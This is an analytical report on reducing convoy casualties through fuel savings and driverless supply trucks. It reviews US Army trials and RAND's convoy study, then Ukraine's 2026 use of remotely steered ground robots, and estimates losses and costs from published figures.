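Eady and colleagues wrote their report because they wanted the Army to use less fuel and water, so that fewer convoys would have to travel, not to promote driverless trucks. They begin with Richard Zilmer, a Marine general in Iraq's Anbar province, who in 2006 asked the Pentagon for alternative energy at outlying bases to take convoys off the road. The casualty factor was meant for a planning program that compares energy investments, to estimate how many lives each would save.

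In one of their examples, a brigade adds thin solar panels to its generators. The panels cut generator fuel use by 75 percent, but generators use so little of the brigade's fuel that its total fuel use falls by only 1.2 percent. They estimate that equipping 20 brigades this way would avoid about four casualties in five years. In another example, they calculate that cutting the fuel use of 20 brigades by 10 percent would avoid 35 casualties over the same period. Army Technology repeated that figure.

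Both results are almost six times too high. The paper derives the factor by counting each gallon as one convoy trip, but these examples multiply it by the convoys on all four legs of the route. A brigade needs about 24 convoys a year on the first method and 136 on the second. Used consistently, the factor gives about six casualties avoided instead of 35, and fewer than one for the solar panels. The error favours the investments the paper was meant to encourage, though there is no sign that it was deliberate.

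Saving fuel across a whole theatre is more promising than these examples suggest, because 20 brigades would burn less than a tenth of the fuel the Army bought for Iraq. In their material on powering the Army, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, identified technologies that should cut the fuel needed in the field for a given mission by a third. Based on the 2009 report's cargo split, using a third less fuel in both countries in 2007 would have meant roughly 57 fewer casualties. Fewer trips also protect escorts and contractors, who may still be on the road even if the trucks are driverless.

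The saving may be larger still because convoys burn fuel themselves. Regnier, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *The Logistics Burden in Fully Burdened Cost Estimates*, call this the multiplier effect. If trucks and escorts burn a tenth of the fuel they set out with on each leg, delivering 100 gallons takes 111 gallons at the start for one leg and 152 for four. Over four legs, each gallon saved at the front would save about another half gallon in transport.

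But armies have found it hard to use less fuel. Government Executive's *High energy demands are compromising military operations, science board finds* (2008) reports that a task force criticised the Pentagon for having no plan to manage its energy risks, despite an earlier warning. The heavier armoured vehicles that protected soldiers from roadside bombs burned more fuel than the Humvees they replaced, and so needed more convoys. Daehner and colleagues found that the armoured brigade the Army was planning for 2020 would use 36 percent more fuel than the existing one. Without a new fighting vehicle, which the Pentagon cancelled during their study, the increase would be 12 percent.

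Reactors would save more diesel than solar panels. Vitali and colleagues used the 52 percent figure to argue for reactors, as Griffin did for self-driving trucks. The National Academies committee judged reactors impractical for an expeditionary force because they are hard to transport and take days to set up and cool down. According to Physics Today, it recommended that forward bases keep relying on diesel and aviation fuel until at least 2035.

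Saving fuel also doesn't reduce the 30 percent of cargo that is neither fuel nor water. Ammunition, for example, still has to be delivered, with or without a driver. Automation and lower fuel use can work together, though, particularly if trucks without crews can do without armour and so burn less fuel.

### Vehicle accidents

The resupply casualties in the 2009 report were killed or wounded in action, so if automation also prevented accidents, that would be an additional benefit. GAO's *Military Vehicles* (2021) examined noncombat vehicle accidents in the Army and Marine Corps from fiscal 2010 to 2019. The services reported 3,753 accidents, which killed 123 service members. Roll Call's *GAO* (2021) reports that 101 of the dead were Army soldiers. Janes reports that 342 of the accidents were in the two most serious classes, which cover deaths, permanent disabilities, the hospitalization of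 several people, or at least $500,000 in damage.

Driver inattention was among the most common causes, along with poor supervision and lack of training. Self-steering trucks might prevent some of these accidents, because a computer does not get distracted. However, most of the deaths happened in the United States, according to *Army and Marines Aren't Doing Enough to Prevent Deadly Vehicle Accidents* (2021), and the vehicles included tanks and infantry carriers as well as trucks. New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024) reports that most rollovers involved Humvees, which are not the trucks the Army is automating for convoys. The total of 123 deaths is therefore not a measure of how many lives driverless supply trucks would have saved.

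Accidents in the war zones are more relevant. *Causes of Nonbattle Injury Fatalities Among U.S. Army Soldiers*, an Army report covering Iraq and Afghanistan from 2001 to 2006, gives a contributing cause for 73 land transport deaths. These were 37 percent of the total, which implies about 197 land transport deaths. If one in ten of the resupply casualties from 2003 to 2007 died, attacks on supply convoys killed about 300 people. The accident total covers all military driving, not just supply runs, but accidents were clearly a substantial danger on those roads.

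Drowning was the leading factor in the deaths with a recorded cause. Nobody would drown if an unoccupied truck slid into a canal, but a self-steering truck would protect a soldier aboard only by staying on the road. Some remedies, such as enforcing safety rules and improving driver training, are much cheaper than either kind of truck. GAO found that units enforced speed limits and seat belt use inconsistently, and often ran driving courses in less time than planned, with little of it spent at the wheel.

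## Convoy models and truck trials

The yearly casualty counts are an upper limit on the casualties that driverless trucks could have prevented on Iraqi and Afghan roads. How close an army could get to that limit depends partly on how many people it can take out of each convoy. *Automating Army Convoys* (McKay et al., 2020), a RAND study, tried to estimate that number and looked for arrangements that the US Army could use within one to five years.

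### RAND's three convoys

RAND estimates that, compared with current practice, convoys would put 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk with monitoring drivers, 37 percent fewer with leader-follower and 78 percent fewer with full autonomy. These figures measure the reduction in soldiers on the road, not casualties avoided, which would also depend on how dangerous the road was for the remaining soldiers.

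RAND's announcement of the study omits the number of trucks and escorts in the "current practices" convoy. The 48-person convoy behind the 2009 casualty factor allows a rough check. It had 16 supply trucks with two people each and four gun trucks with four each. The table assumes that the gun trucks keep their crews. With monitoring drivers, one fully crewed supply truck leads the other 15. With empty followers, each lead truck controls at most four followers, the number Johnson and colleagues gave for 2021 technology.

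| Arrangement | People on the road | Reduction | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in every supply truck | 48 | | |
| One monitoring driver in each of 15 followers | 33 | 31% | 28% |
| Four crewed lead trucks, 12 empty followers | 24 | 50% | 37% |
| No crews in any supply truck | 16 | 67% | 78% |

RAND's figure for monitoring drivers closely matches this convoy. RAND's leader-follower saving is much smaller than the table's, so RAND probably kept more people on the road, perhaps as extra escorts or stand-by drivers. For the fully unmanned convoy, RAND's saving is larger, which suggests that some of the escorts would be removed too. Even so, 22 percent of the soldiers would remain at risk, although all the vehicles are supposed to be unoccupied, and the announcement does not say where those soldiers would be.

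The U.S. Army's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in favour of the technology, gives a far more optimistic example. A hypothetical convoy of 20 vehicles, each with a driver and an assistant, goes from 40 soldiers to two, a 95 percent cut. But the example has no separate escorts, and its single lead vehicle would have to control 19 followers when the Army's goal was nine. The percentage cut for a driverless convoy depends on whether the gun trucks are counted, so any quoted figure needs to make that clear.

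### What happens when a truck stalls

Suppose the fourth truck in a line of ten meets a fallen tree and its software cannot find a way past. On a narrow road, the six trucks behind it have to stop. The three in front can either drive on, which splits the escorts between two groups, or wait, which leaves the whole convoy stopped in a place nobody chose. Ambushers need a convoy to stop, and in July 2009 the attackers in southern Afghanistan had to use bombs to slow one down. A driver monitoring the truck from the cab could take the wheel within seconds, but if nobody is aboard, somebody has to walk to it.

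Long convoys make this worse, because any one truck can stop the rest. Nine trucks that each stall once in 1,000 miles cover 450 miles between them on a 50-mile trip. If their stalls are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one will stall on the way. A commander who runs the trip every day could expect a stall on two or three trips a week.

That is the main reason RAND recommended starting with a monitoring driver in every truck. McKay said companies had mostly tested self-driving technology on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs, whereas an Army convoy might meet open terrain, herds of animals and enemy fire. In 2020 he thought the Army could already adapt the monitoring-driver arrangement for towns and highways, but that leader-follower was several years away even on highways. His report's abstract said it might be many years before fully unmanned trucks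 could cope with rough terrain or an attack.

By RAND's figures, a convoy that used to expose 100 soldiers would expose 72 with monitoring drivers and 63 with leader-follower, so the recommendation would keep nine more soldiers on the road to guard against stalls. This is worthwhile if having drivers in the cabs lowers the average risk to everyone in the convoy by more than an eighth, since 63 is seven-eighths of 72. That seems plausible on a road where ambushes are common, but less so on one where the danger is a single buried bomb, which kills whoever is above it whether or not the convoy is moving.

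RAND also warned that pressure to use the trucks might build before the Army had fixed their problems, and it advised the Army to assess their readiness accurately. If a bomb killed a driver, for example, an official would struggle to explain why a self-driving kit was still in a warehouse when the danger a stalled truck might pose to other soldiers was only hypothetical. RAND also wanted clear technical requirements, particularly for protection against cyberattack.

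### If commanders order more convoys

RAND's percentages are for a single convoy. The number of soldiers hurt in a month also depends on how many convoys run, and a commander who risks fewer people on each trip may approve trips that would not have been worth the risk before.

A hypothetical headquarters sends out 100 convoys a month with 100 soldiers in each, for a total of 10,000 soldier-trips. It then switches to leader-follower, which cuts each convoy to 63 soldiers. The staff start approving runs for spare parts that used to wait, and second deliveries to outposts that used to get one. At 159 convoys a month, they are back to about 10,000 soldier-trips, even though each convoy puts fewer soldiers at risk. In general, if an arrangement cuts the number at risk per convoy by a fraction *r*, the saving disappears once the number of convoys has grown by a fraction 1/(1 − *r*) − 1.

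| Arrangement | Soldiers per convoy | Convoys that make 10,000 soldier-trips | Increase that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 100 | |
| Monitoring drivers | 72 | 139 | 39% |
| Leader-follower | 63 | 159 | 59% |
| Full autonomy | 22 | 455 | 355% |

This calculation is not RAND's, and its assumptions could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that casualties are proportional to the number of soldiers on the road. But the remaining soldiers in a leader-follower convoy ride in the lead truck and the escorts, and attackers who know that the other trucks are empty have good reason to aim at the vehicles with people in them. If that raised the risk to each remaining soldier by 20 percent, an increase of only 32 percent in the number of convoys would cancel the reduction in casualties. Extra trips might also be more dangerous than the old ones, because commanders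 presumably made the safest and most necessary runs first. On the other hand, an enemy has less time to bury a bomb in a road that convoys use all day.

The calculation also assumes that the soldiers who leave the trucks go somewhere safe. C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018) suggested that taking the crews out of a seven-truck convoy would free 14 to 21 soldiers, who could escort convoys in better-armoured vehicles. They would probably be safer there than in a cargo truck, but the number of soldiers on the road would not fall.

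Finally, the calculation covers only the convoy. If the extra trips bring ammunition to a platoon that would otherwise have run out, they may save more lives at the front than are lost on the road. Commanders could have good reasons to go past the break-even point, but they should know when they are doing so.

The US Army has not put these trucks into regular service, so there is no evidence yet that automation has led to more convoys, but officials' statements suggest that this is the intent. In Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021), a project official said that robots would let a fleet "make more turns" with the same vehicles because robots need no rest. In February 2025, Major General Michelle Donahue, who ran the Army's logistics command, said she expected divisional truck companies with the new system to raise their sustained throughput by 50 percent, according to Breaking Defense's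 *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025).

If all of that 50 percent came from additional convoys of the same size, soldier-trips would rise 8 percent with monitoring drivers, fall about 5 percent with leader-follower, and fall 67 percent with full autonomy. But throughput is the amount of cargo delivered, and a company could also raise it by running longer convoys or breaking down less often. Donahue was describing an expectation, and nobody had measured the result. Still, the increase he expected could use up nearly all the benefit of leader-follower, which the Army was then developing, so the effect deserves more attention than it gets. A unit that receives the trucks could easily check for it by recording soldier-trips as well as deliveries.

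### The demonstrations of 2014

The Army had been demonstrating driverless convoys for years before RAND's study. On January 14, 2014, officials at Fort Hood, Texas, watched two driverless Palletized Load System trucks, heavy trucks that load and unload their own cargo, and a driverless tractor-trailer work with a crewed Humvee gun truck. The driverless vehicles used the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System (AMAS), a kit for existing trucks, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned vehicle demonstration showcases leap-ahead technology* (2014). Lockheed Martin (2014), which made the kit with the Army's vehicle research centre, said the trucks had dealt with hazards and obstacles in an urban setting, including oncoming traffic.

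In May the partners ran a longer convoy at the Savannah River Site, a Department of Energy reservation in South Carolina. The U.S. Army reported that seven trucks travelled at up to 40 miles an hour. Lockheed Martin (2014) reported that some of these tests went beyond the leader-follower model by using an unmanned lead vehicle. The driverless vehicles were not always empty, as one of the Army's photographs shows a colonel riding in a heavy equipment transporter at the event.

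In a third demonstration, on August 20, a simulated roadside bomb went off as a convoy drove along a simulated highway, according to *Marines, Army look to future of autonomous ground vehicles* (Brady, 2014). The demonstration was meant to test how well the system detected obstacles so that the convoy could manoeuvre around them.

All of these accounts come from the Army, the Marine Corps or the manufacturer, and they describe events staged for senior visitors. They are good evidence that the trucks could do these things on the day, but poor evidence of how often they would fail. Six years after an unmanned lead vehicle led a convoy around Savannah River, RAND judged that the technology for a fully autonomous Army convoy did not exist. RAND could still be right despite the successful demonstration, because a supply system has to complete hundreds of runs on whatever roads there are, rather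 than one on a prepared route.

### Leader-follower from 2017 to 2023

In 2017 the Army set up a longer test, Expedient Leader-Follower, in which soldiers would use the trucks. In 2018 it awarded Oshkosh Defense, which builds the Palletized Load System, $49 million to install the first 70 autonomy kits (Microwave Journal, *US Army Awards Oshkosh $49M to Bring Autonomous Technology to Battlefield*). An Oshkosh engineer told C4ISRNET that the truck "actually drives very, very human".

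By 2021 the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, had 60 of the systems. Aerotech News' *Autonomous vehicles make debut at the National Training Center* (2022) gives the fullest account of how the soldiers used them. Sergeant Brian Killebrew said it took about two weeks to learn the basics of operating the trucks, which could run by remote control, along satellite waypoints or behind a lead vehicle.

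Before April 2022 the company's trucks had covered more than 281,551 miles, most of it apparently ordinary driving. The trucks drove themselves for about 6,162 miles with a safety driver aboard and about 2,115 with nobody aboard. The miles with an empty cab were less than 1 percent of the total, an average of 35 miles for each of the 60 systems.

That April the company took the trucks to the National Training Center in California, where the Army trains whole brigades on a large desert road network. The trucks drove close to 200 miles with nobody aboard and another 200 with passengers who did not touch the controls. If these are truck-miles, a full line of nine followers would have covered the 200 empty miles in a trip of about 22 miles. Hector Vazquez, a logistics specialist with Army Futures Command, called the mileage "an outstanding feat" and said the centre had let his team test almost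 every aspect of the trucks. The article does not report whether Killebrew, who explained how the trucks worked, would have trusted them on a dangerous road. It also does not report how often a truck stopped or a soldier had to step in, which matters more than the mileage.

The distances are too short to establish reliability in any case. Even if no truck stalled in those 2,115 driverless miles, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one stall in about 700 miles. That figure comes from a standard statistical rule for trials with no failures, which divides three by the distance to give the highest plausible failure rate at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, nearly half of all 50-mile trips with nine followers would include at least one stall. The Army would have needed many times more driverless miles to show that stalls were rare enough to ignore.

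Before the 2022 exercises, Defense Daily's *Army Leader-Follower Program Heading For Large Exercise; Nearing Production Readiness* nevertheless reported that an Army official thought the trucks were close to ready for production. Engineers had also been adding features. According to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, the trucks could form a column on command, park themselves in a line and reverse with a trailer.

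In 2023 the Army closed the programme anyway. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reported that the Army paid the contractors to turn the robot trucks back into ordinary ones and return them to the force. One contractor, Robotic Research, said it had received $53.1 million for 60 months of work. The Army said it would now buy commercial technology instead of developing its own, and did not say that the trucks had failed. The change of policy is a believable reason, because private companies were spending heavily on self-driving vehicles at the time, but an army that was sure its system worked would probably have kept some of the trucks running until the replacement arrived.

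Outside scrutiny of these programmes is limited. GAO's 2012 report on the cancelled navigation system covered earlier robots, and it used interviews and the Army's and contractor's own test reports. The convoy trucks' mileage figures and the claims that they are ready come from people working on the project.

### Ambushes on a training range

More miles on a range would give a better estimate of how often trucks stall by accident, but would be less useful for predicting stalls that an attacker causes in an ambush. An attacker who wants to stop a driverless convoy will try things until he finds what confuses the software, perhaps a few parked cars, a sheet hung across the road, or a flock of goats. Testers can put obstacles in front of a truck, but they are unlikely to think of everything that somebody with months to watch the convoys would. Engineers will fix the problems testers find, and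 the attacker will try something else.

The other difficulty is that the bomb at Savannah River was simulated. A real bomb can tear off the sensors that the truck needs to detect the obstacle, fill the road with smoke, and kill the lead crew that nine trucks are following. In Military Times' account of leader-follower, a human driver steps in at an ambush to steer around the obstacle and back onto the route. On a range, he does this knowing that nobody will shoot him. A safe trial cannot measure how quickly a soldier will leave an armoured vehicle under fire to recover a load of bottled water, or determine whether his commander should order him to.

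Testers can still use a range to answer narrower questions, and the Army would learn a lot from doing so in public. They can jam the radio and satellite signals, cover the cameras with mud, switch off the lead truck without warning, and time how long it takes to get the convoy moving again. Commanders would then know how long they would be stopped, though not what the enemy would do in the meantime.

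### The search for a commercial system

After closing its leader-follower program, the Army asked companies for kits that would turn existing trucks into robots, a product it called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, ran the competition and wanted winners to be able to convert up to six vehicles within a year and at least 50 within 30 months. In December 2023 the Army signed agreements worth $14.8 million with Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics, each of which was to deliver four prototypes (Higgins 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*).

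The requirements were more modest than the earlier hopes. In a 2023 briefing, PM Force Projection, the Army office in charge, described a group of up to four followers rather than nine, and an "incremental approach" towards full autonomy. Soldiers could still drive the trucks manually. This would allow for RAND's monitoring driver, though the Army did not commit to one in the briefing.

Breaking Defense's *What is preventing the Army from integrating autonomous vehicles into its formations?* (2024) listed software, communications and mobility as continuing difficulties, along with the Army's own procurement bureaucracy. By early 2025 the Army had narrowed the contest to Carnegie and Forterra, and planned to try their trucks at an exercise in California and with the 3rd Infantry Division in Georgia. But Congress had not passed a defence spending bill for the year. Donahue had expected fielding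 in 12 to 18 months, but said it could take 24 if the money for the next tests did not arrive. Janes reported the same warning.

The schedule kept changing. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* put the first prototypes in early fiscal 2028, but when the Army chose Carnegie in 2026, it moved the date up to the middle of fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027. In June the Army asked Carnegie to propose terms for a ten-year production contract without further competition, according to SamSearch's copy of the notice. No award appears to have been announced by early December. If Carnegie meets the latest date, a unit will have prototypes about seven years after the 2020 roll-out that C4ISRNET had reported as possible.

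### Supply vehicles in late 2026

The Army still puts a person in the driver's seat when it tests self-driving vehicles on its own bases. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that five teams brought self-driving cars, vans and trucks to Fort Benning in Georgia in November 2026. They are competing for up to $30 million in prizes, and the military has more than 150,000 such vehicles to replace. People drive the routes first so that the teams can map them. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* adds that each vehicle will carry a safety driver during the tests and that the routes avoid the airfield and the places where the Army keeps ammunition.

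Yet some of the vehicles the Army wants for much more dangerous places will have no driver's seat. In August 2026 it chose five companies for Project Sustainment, which is meant to automate deliveries along high-risk routes (Molinelli, 2026, *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*). One of them, American Rheinmetall, has two years to deliver four hybrid vehicles that soldiers will direct by speaking in ordinary language (Truck News, *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*). The trucks it is developing will have no cab or manual steering, according to New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics*.

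RAND's first step is impossible with a truck that has no cab. If the truck stalls, nobody can climb in and drive it away. The developers' answer is to make it cheap enough to lose. That is reasonable for a small vehicle travelling alone, because nobody has to walk out and fetch it, though the soldiers waiting for it go short. It works much less well for a loaded heavy truck blocking the only road with a crewed escort stuck behind it. RAND's case for a monitoring driver is therefore strongest for large convoys in the rear and weakest for single robots near the front.

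The Pentagon is also paying for driverless fuel deliveries. Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026) describes a $5.9 million order for uncrewed boats and ground vehicles with extra fuel tanks, all under one planning system. Fuel is the cargo that made the tanker drivers on the way to Kushmand fear for their lives, so the case for removing the driver is as strong here as anywhere.

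Recent trials of smaller robots have at least produced some public criticism. Soldiers tested supply vehicles from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026, and evaluators found that some could not cope with the terrain and others were too top-heavy to be stable (MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*). Although combustion engines are noisy, some soldiers wanted them until batteries improve, because batteries are hard to ship across the Pacific and perform badly in the cold. The Army has also planned cold-weather tests at Camp Ripley in Minnesota (Peck, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, 2026). The companies in Hawaii had about 45 days to improve their machines before a further assessment on missions designed with a unit. The Army could then buy prototypes from one to three of them.

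## Supply robots in Ukraine

The US Army closed its leader-follower programme without putting the trucks into regular service, but Ukraine's forces now complete more than 30,000 supply and evacuation missions a month with uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), despite attacks by Russian drone pilots. Most of these UGVs are small and travel alone, so one that breaks down does not trap a convoy behind it. Soldiers steer nearly all of them remotely, so a person can still refuse to send one.

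### How drones closed the last miles

Near the front, Russian pilots steer first-person view (FPV) drones into targets using the drones' own cameras. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), there are now so many of these drones that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies or collect the wounded there. Ukrainians call the strip along the front the kill zone, and it does not go away as the kill zone of a roadside ambush does.

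Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how supplies reach the front. Large trucks take them to a distribution point in the rear. Soldiers then move them to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. The loads get smaller at each transfer, and the activity creates patterns that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Drones also force units to scatter and dig in, which means they need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials just as delivery has become more dangerous. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

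Heavy aerial drones now bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. Ground robots carry supplies from the last place a vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the positions beyond it. They carry 200 to 700 kg, depending on the type, according to Indyukhova's (2026) report for the German broadcaster DW, *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*. They are easy to see when they move, so units avoid sending them out in daylight, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

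### One delivery, from the workshop to the front

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes one delivery by Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. In the evening, mechanics load a robot called Tarhan, essentially a box on a chassis, onto a trailer and hide it under a tarpaulin. After an hour on the road, the pickup towing it stops for a chief sergeant with the call sign Demon. Soldiers stack nearly 200 kg of ammunition, water and other supplies on the robot. They put on helmets and body armour for the more dangerous stretch to the launch site, where they work quickly because a Russian drone could strike at any moment. Demon calls the operator and waves at the robot's camera. About a minute later, the robot rolls off the trailer and drives down a dirt path.

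The operator, call sign Hornet, steers the robot by camera feed from dozens of kilometres away. The robot travels at about eight kilometres an hour, in the dark, over snow and ice. Hornet sees the soldiers at the position take their supplies, and then the robot has to return over the same ground. At eight kilometres an hour, a round trip to a position ten kilometres from the launch site would take two and a half hours, but real trips can take longer. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that one unit's Termit robot made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, an average of nearly five hours a sortie.

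Demon used to take the supplies forward himself. Now he goes only as far as the launch site, which spares him the worst part of the trip. He and Hornet could each object to the delivery, since Demon can see the load and the weather and Hornet can see the route.

Other deliveries go worse. Indyukhova watched soldiers near Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, load several robots at midnight while enemy drones circled five kilometres away. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove the first robot, nicknamed Dream, while a second crew at another command post flew a reconnaissance drone above it. Dream had to stop halfway because of an enemy drone. About an hour later Dream came under attack, and the company watched on their screens as its cargo caught fire. The other robots got through, and the commander said that "the main thing is that no people die."

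The robots depend on their communications link. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine and bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute that Ukrainians control them through Starlink satellite terminals, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable or relays carried by aerial drones, depending on the range, terrain and jamming. Russian and friendly jamming both interfere with radio control, and Starlink can be slow enough to degrade the video. In Afghanistan, Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit. If the link failed, his team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

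A Ukrainian operator can often see the surroundings from a drone overhead as well as the ground from the robot's low camera, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) explains. With both views, the operator may know more about the next kilometre than a driver at the wheel would, although neither view will show a buried mine.

### Who does the steering

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because people operate them remotely. If a drone destroys the robot, the operator survives.

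In late November 2026, soldiers of Khartiia's Lava regiment reported an exception, a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission without anyone steering (Mukhina, 2026). The soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a three-dimensional model of it. On the way, the robot used cameras and sensors to find its position and detect obstacles, while the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones.

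UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports the soldiers' claim that the mission was the first of its kind in the world. The claim is hard to check, but an experienced robot unit would be unlikely to call self-driving a breakthrough if other units were already using it every night. So people probably steered the robots on almost all of the more than 170,000 missions that Ukraine's forces recorded in the first ten months of 2026.

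The soldiers also gave another reason for self-driving: the robot can keep working if Starlink or another link fails. Losing the link matters more for refusal than self-steering does, because a crew watching a self-driving robot can still stop it until the link fails. After that nobody can, even if the crew has just seen civilians on the road ahead. Self-driving also requires somebody to scan the route first, and a crater or a burnt-out vehicle can make the map wrong by the next night.

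Robots may also change who approves a trip. Officers of the Third Army Corps told Ukrainian media that ground robots had cut paperwork, Bidochko reports. Junior officers decide how to carry out the commander's intent, and a battle captain with a live picture coordinates units directly instead of waiting for permission from above. Fewer people can then review a trip and stop it, but the person who decides has a better view of it. No press account of these missions mentions an operator refusing one. That isn't strong evidence that operators never refuse, because commanders who invite reporters along are unlikely to tell them about refusals.

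### Missions from January to October 2026

The defence ministry publishes a monthly total of logistics and evacuation missions. *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (24 Kanal, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the October record, lists all the totals.

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
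| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| Total | 171,253 | |

The October total works out to about one mission every 85 seconds. Growth has slowed since August. The ministry does not seem to have published a total for November by early December, but it did say that troops were filing about 35,000 logistics reports a month for ground robots, according to UA.News' *У бойовій системі DELTA запрацювало відстеження доставки майна на позиції*. A report may not be the same as a confirmed mission, so that figure should not be added to the table as the next monthly total.

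Part of the fourfold rise may come from better record-keeping. Units log their missions in DELTA, the army's digital battlefield system, and in late January the minister ordered the launch of a new DELTA module for this, Mission Control. *Лише за 2 місяці єдину систему управління дронами Mission Control розгорнуто* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that the module reached every corps in late March. By September it was receiving more than nine times as many mission results of all kinds as at the start of the year, while robot missions had risen less than fourfold. The increase in robot missions is too large and too consistent with the purchases of new robots to come only from better record-keeping, but nobody outside the ministry can tell how much of it is real.

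The ministry also has a higher count. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) gives almost 168,000 robot logistics missions in Mission Control by 1 October, while the monthly figures up to then add up to 139,855. The ministry has not explained the difference of about 28,000, which may be missions that units logged but nobody confirmed. Some of those could have failed. By the same date, Mission Control had recorded more than a million supply missions by aerial drones, six times as many as by ground robots, though a ground robot usually carries much more.

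### Three or four missions near Kupiansk

The monthly totals do not include losses, for which the best evidence is what commanders tell reporters. A Khartiia commander said in August that ground robots used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). A company commander with the call sign Mathematician gave the Ukrainian news outlet NV (2026) the same figure for Kupiansk and said robots in other areas last around 15 to 20 missions.

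A robot that lasts three or four missions has roughly a 30 percent chance of being destroyed on each one. The table below, calculated for this report, applies the commanders' figures to the ministry's totals, using the midpoint of each range.

| Missions per robot | Robots used up in October | Robots used up, January to October |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Kupiansk) | about 9,000 | about 48,900 |
| 13.5 (before the decline) | about 2,300 | about 12,700 |
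| 17.5 (other areas) | about 1,800 | about 9,800 |

Losses at Kupiansk cannot be typical. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 robots in 2026 by August, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), and Rivero reports that industry delivered 15,000 in 2025. Even if the army had received all of these robots, they could not have completed 171,253 missions at three or four missions each. If a fifth of the missions were in sectors as bad as Kupiansk and the rest in easier ones, the army would have used up about 17,600 robots in ten months, or four-fifths of the number contracted. Real losses would be higher if the mission totals leave out trips on which the robot never arrived.

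That would explain why Mathematician says his biggest problem is finding enough robots for supply runs. His unit has been turning robots that normally carry machine guns into supply carriers, so it has had to give up some fire-support missions. In April, the president ordered the supply of 50,000 robots, according to the military analyst Ryan (2026). If they were used at the October rate and lasted as long as robots do at Kupiansk, they would run out in less than six months.

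Not every failed trip destroys the robot, and some conditions are worse than these averages suggest. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Battlegroup West destroys 195 Ukrainian UAVs, 50 ground robotic systems* that one Russian army group had destroyed 50 robots in a day. Nobody has verified this, and Russian spokesmen have reason to exaggerate. Still, 50 a day is 1,500 a month, which is below the table's lowest estimate of losses for the whole front.

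Losing this many robots can still make economic sense. Hornet put the loss of two soldiers, an armoured vehicle and its equipment at around 50 million, presumably in hryvnia, and the price of a robot at roughly one million. A robot that lasts 3.5 missions costs about 290,000 hryvnia, or nearly $7,000, per mission. By his figures, the robot is cheaper if the armoured vehicle has more than a 0.6 percent chance of being lost with its crew on a trip. If the vehicle carries ten times as much as the robot, the threshold rises to about 6 percent. Where drones and mines destroy almost a third of the robots on every trip, a larger and more visible vehicle would probably face a risk much higher than 6 percent.

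### The seventh robot

Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces sent six robots to fetch him, and all six were destroyed. A seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko argues that losing six robots to save him was justifiable compared with sending one rescue team after another across the same ground. At Hornet's price, the six robots cost about six million hryvnia, or $140,000.

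Rivero seems to describe the same rescue, but places the soldier 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. The other account, in which the mission covered 64 kilometres, is more plausible. Rivero adds that the soldier travelled in an armoured capsule and that the robot survived at least one mine blast.

This is the clearest case of people ordering a trip they would not have kept ordering with crews aboard, since few commanders would send a seventh crew after losing six. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot to evacuate a wounded man. It drove about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost communications, but the man survived. A driver would have had good reasons to refuse either trip, but the wounded man might have died if he had.

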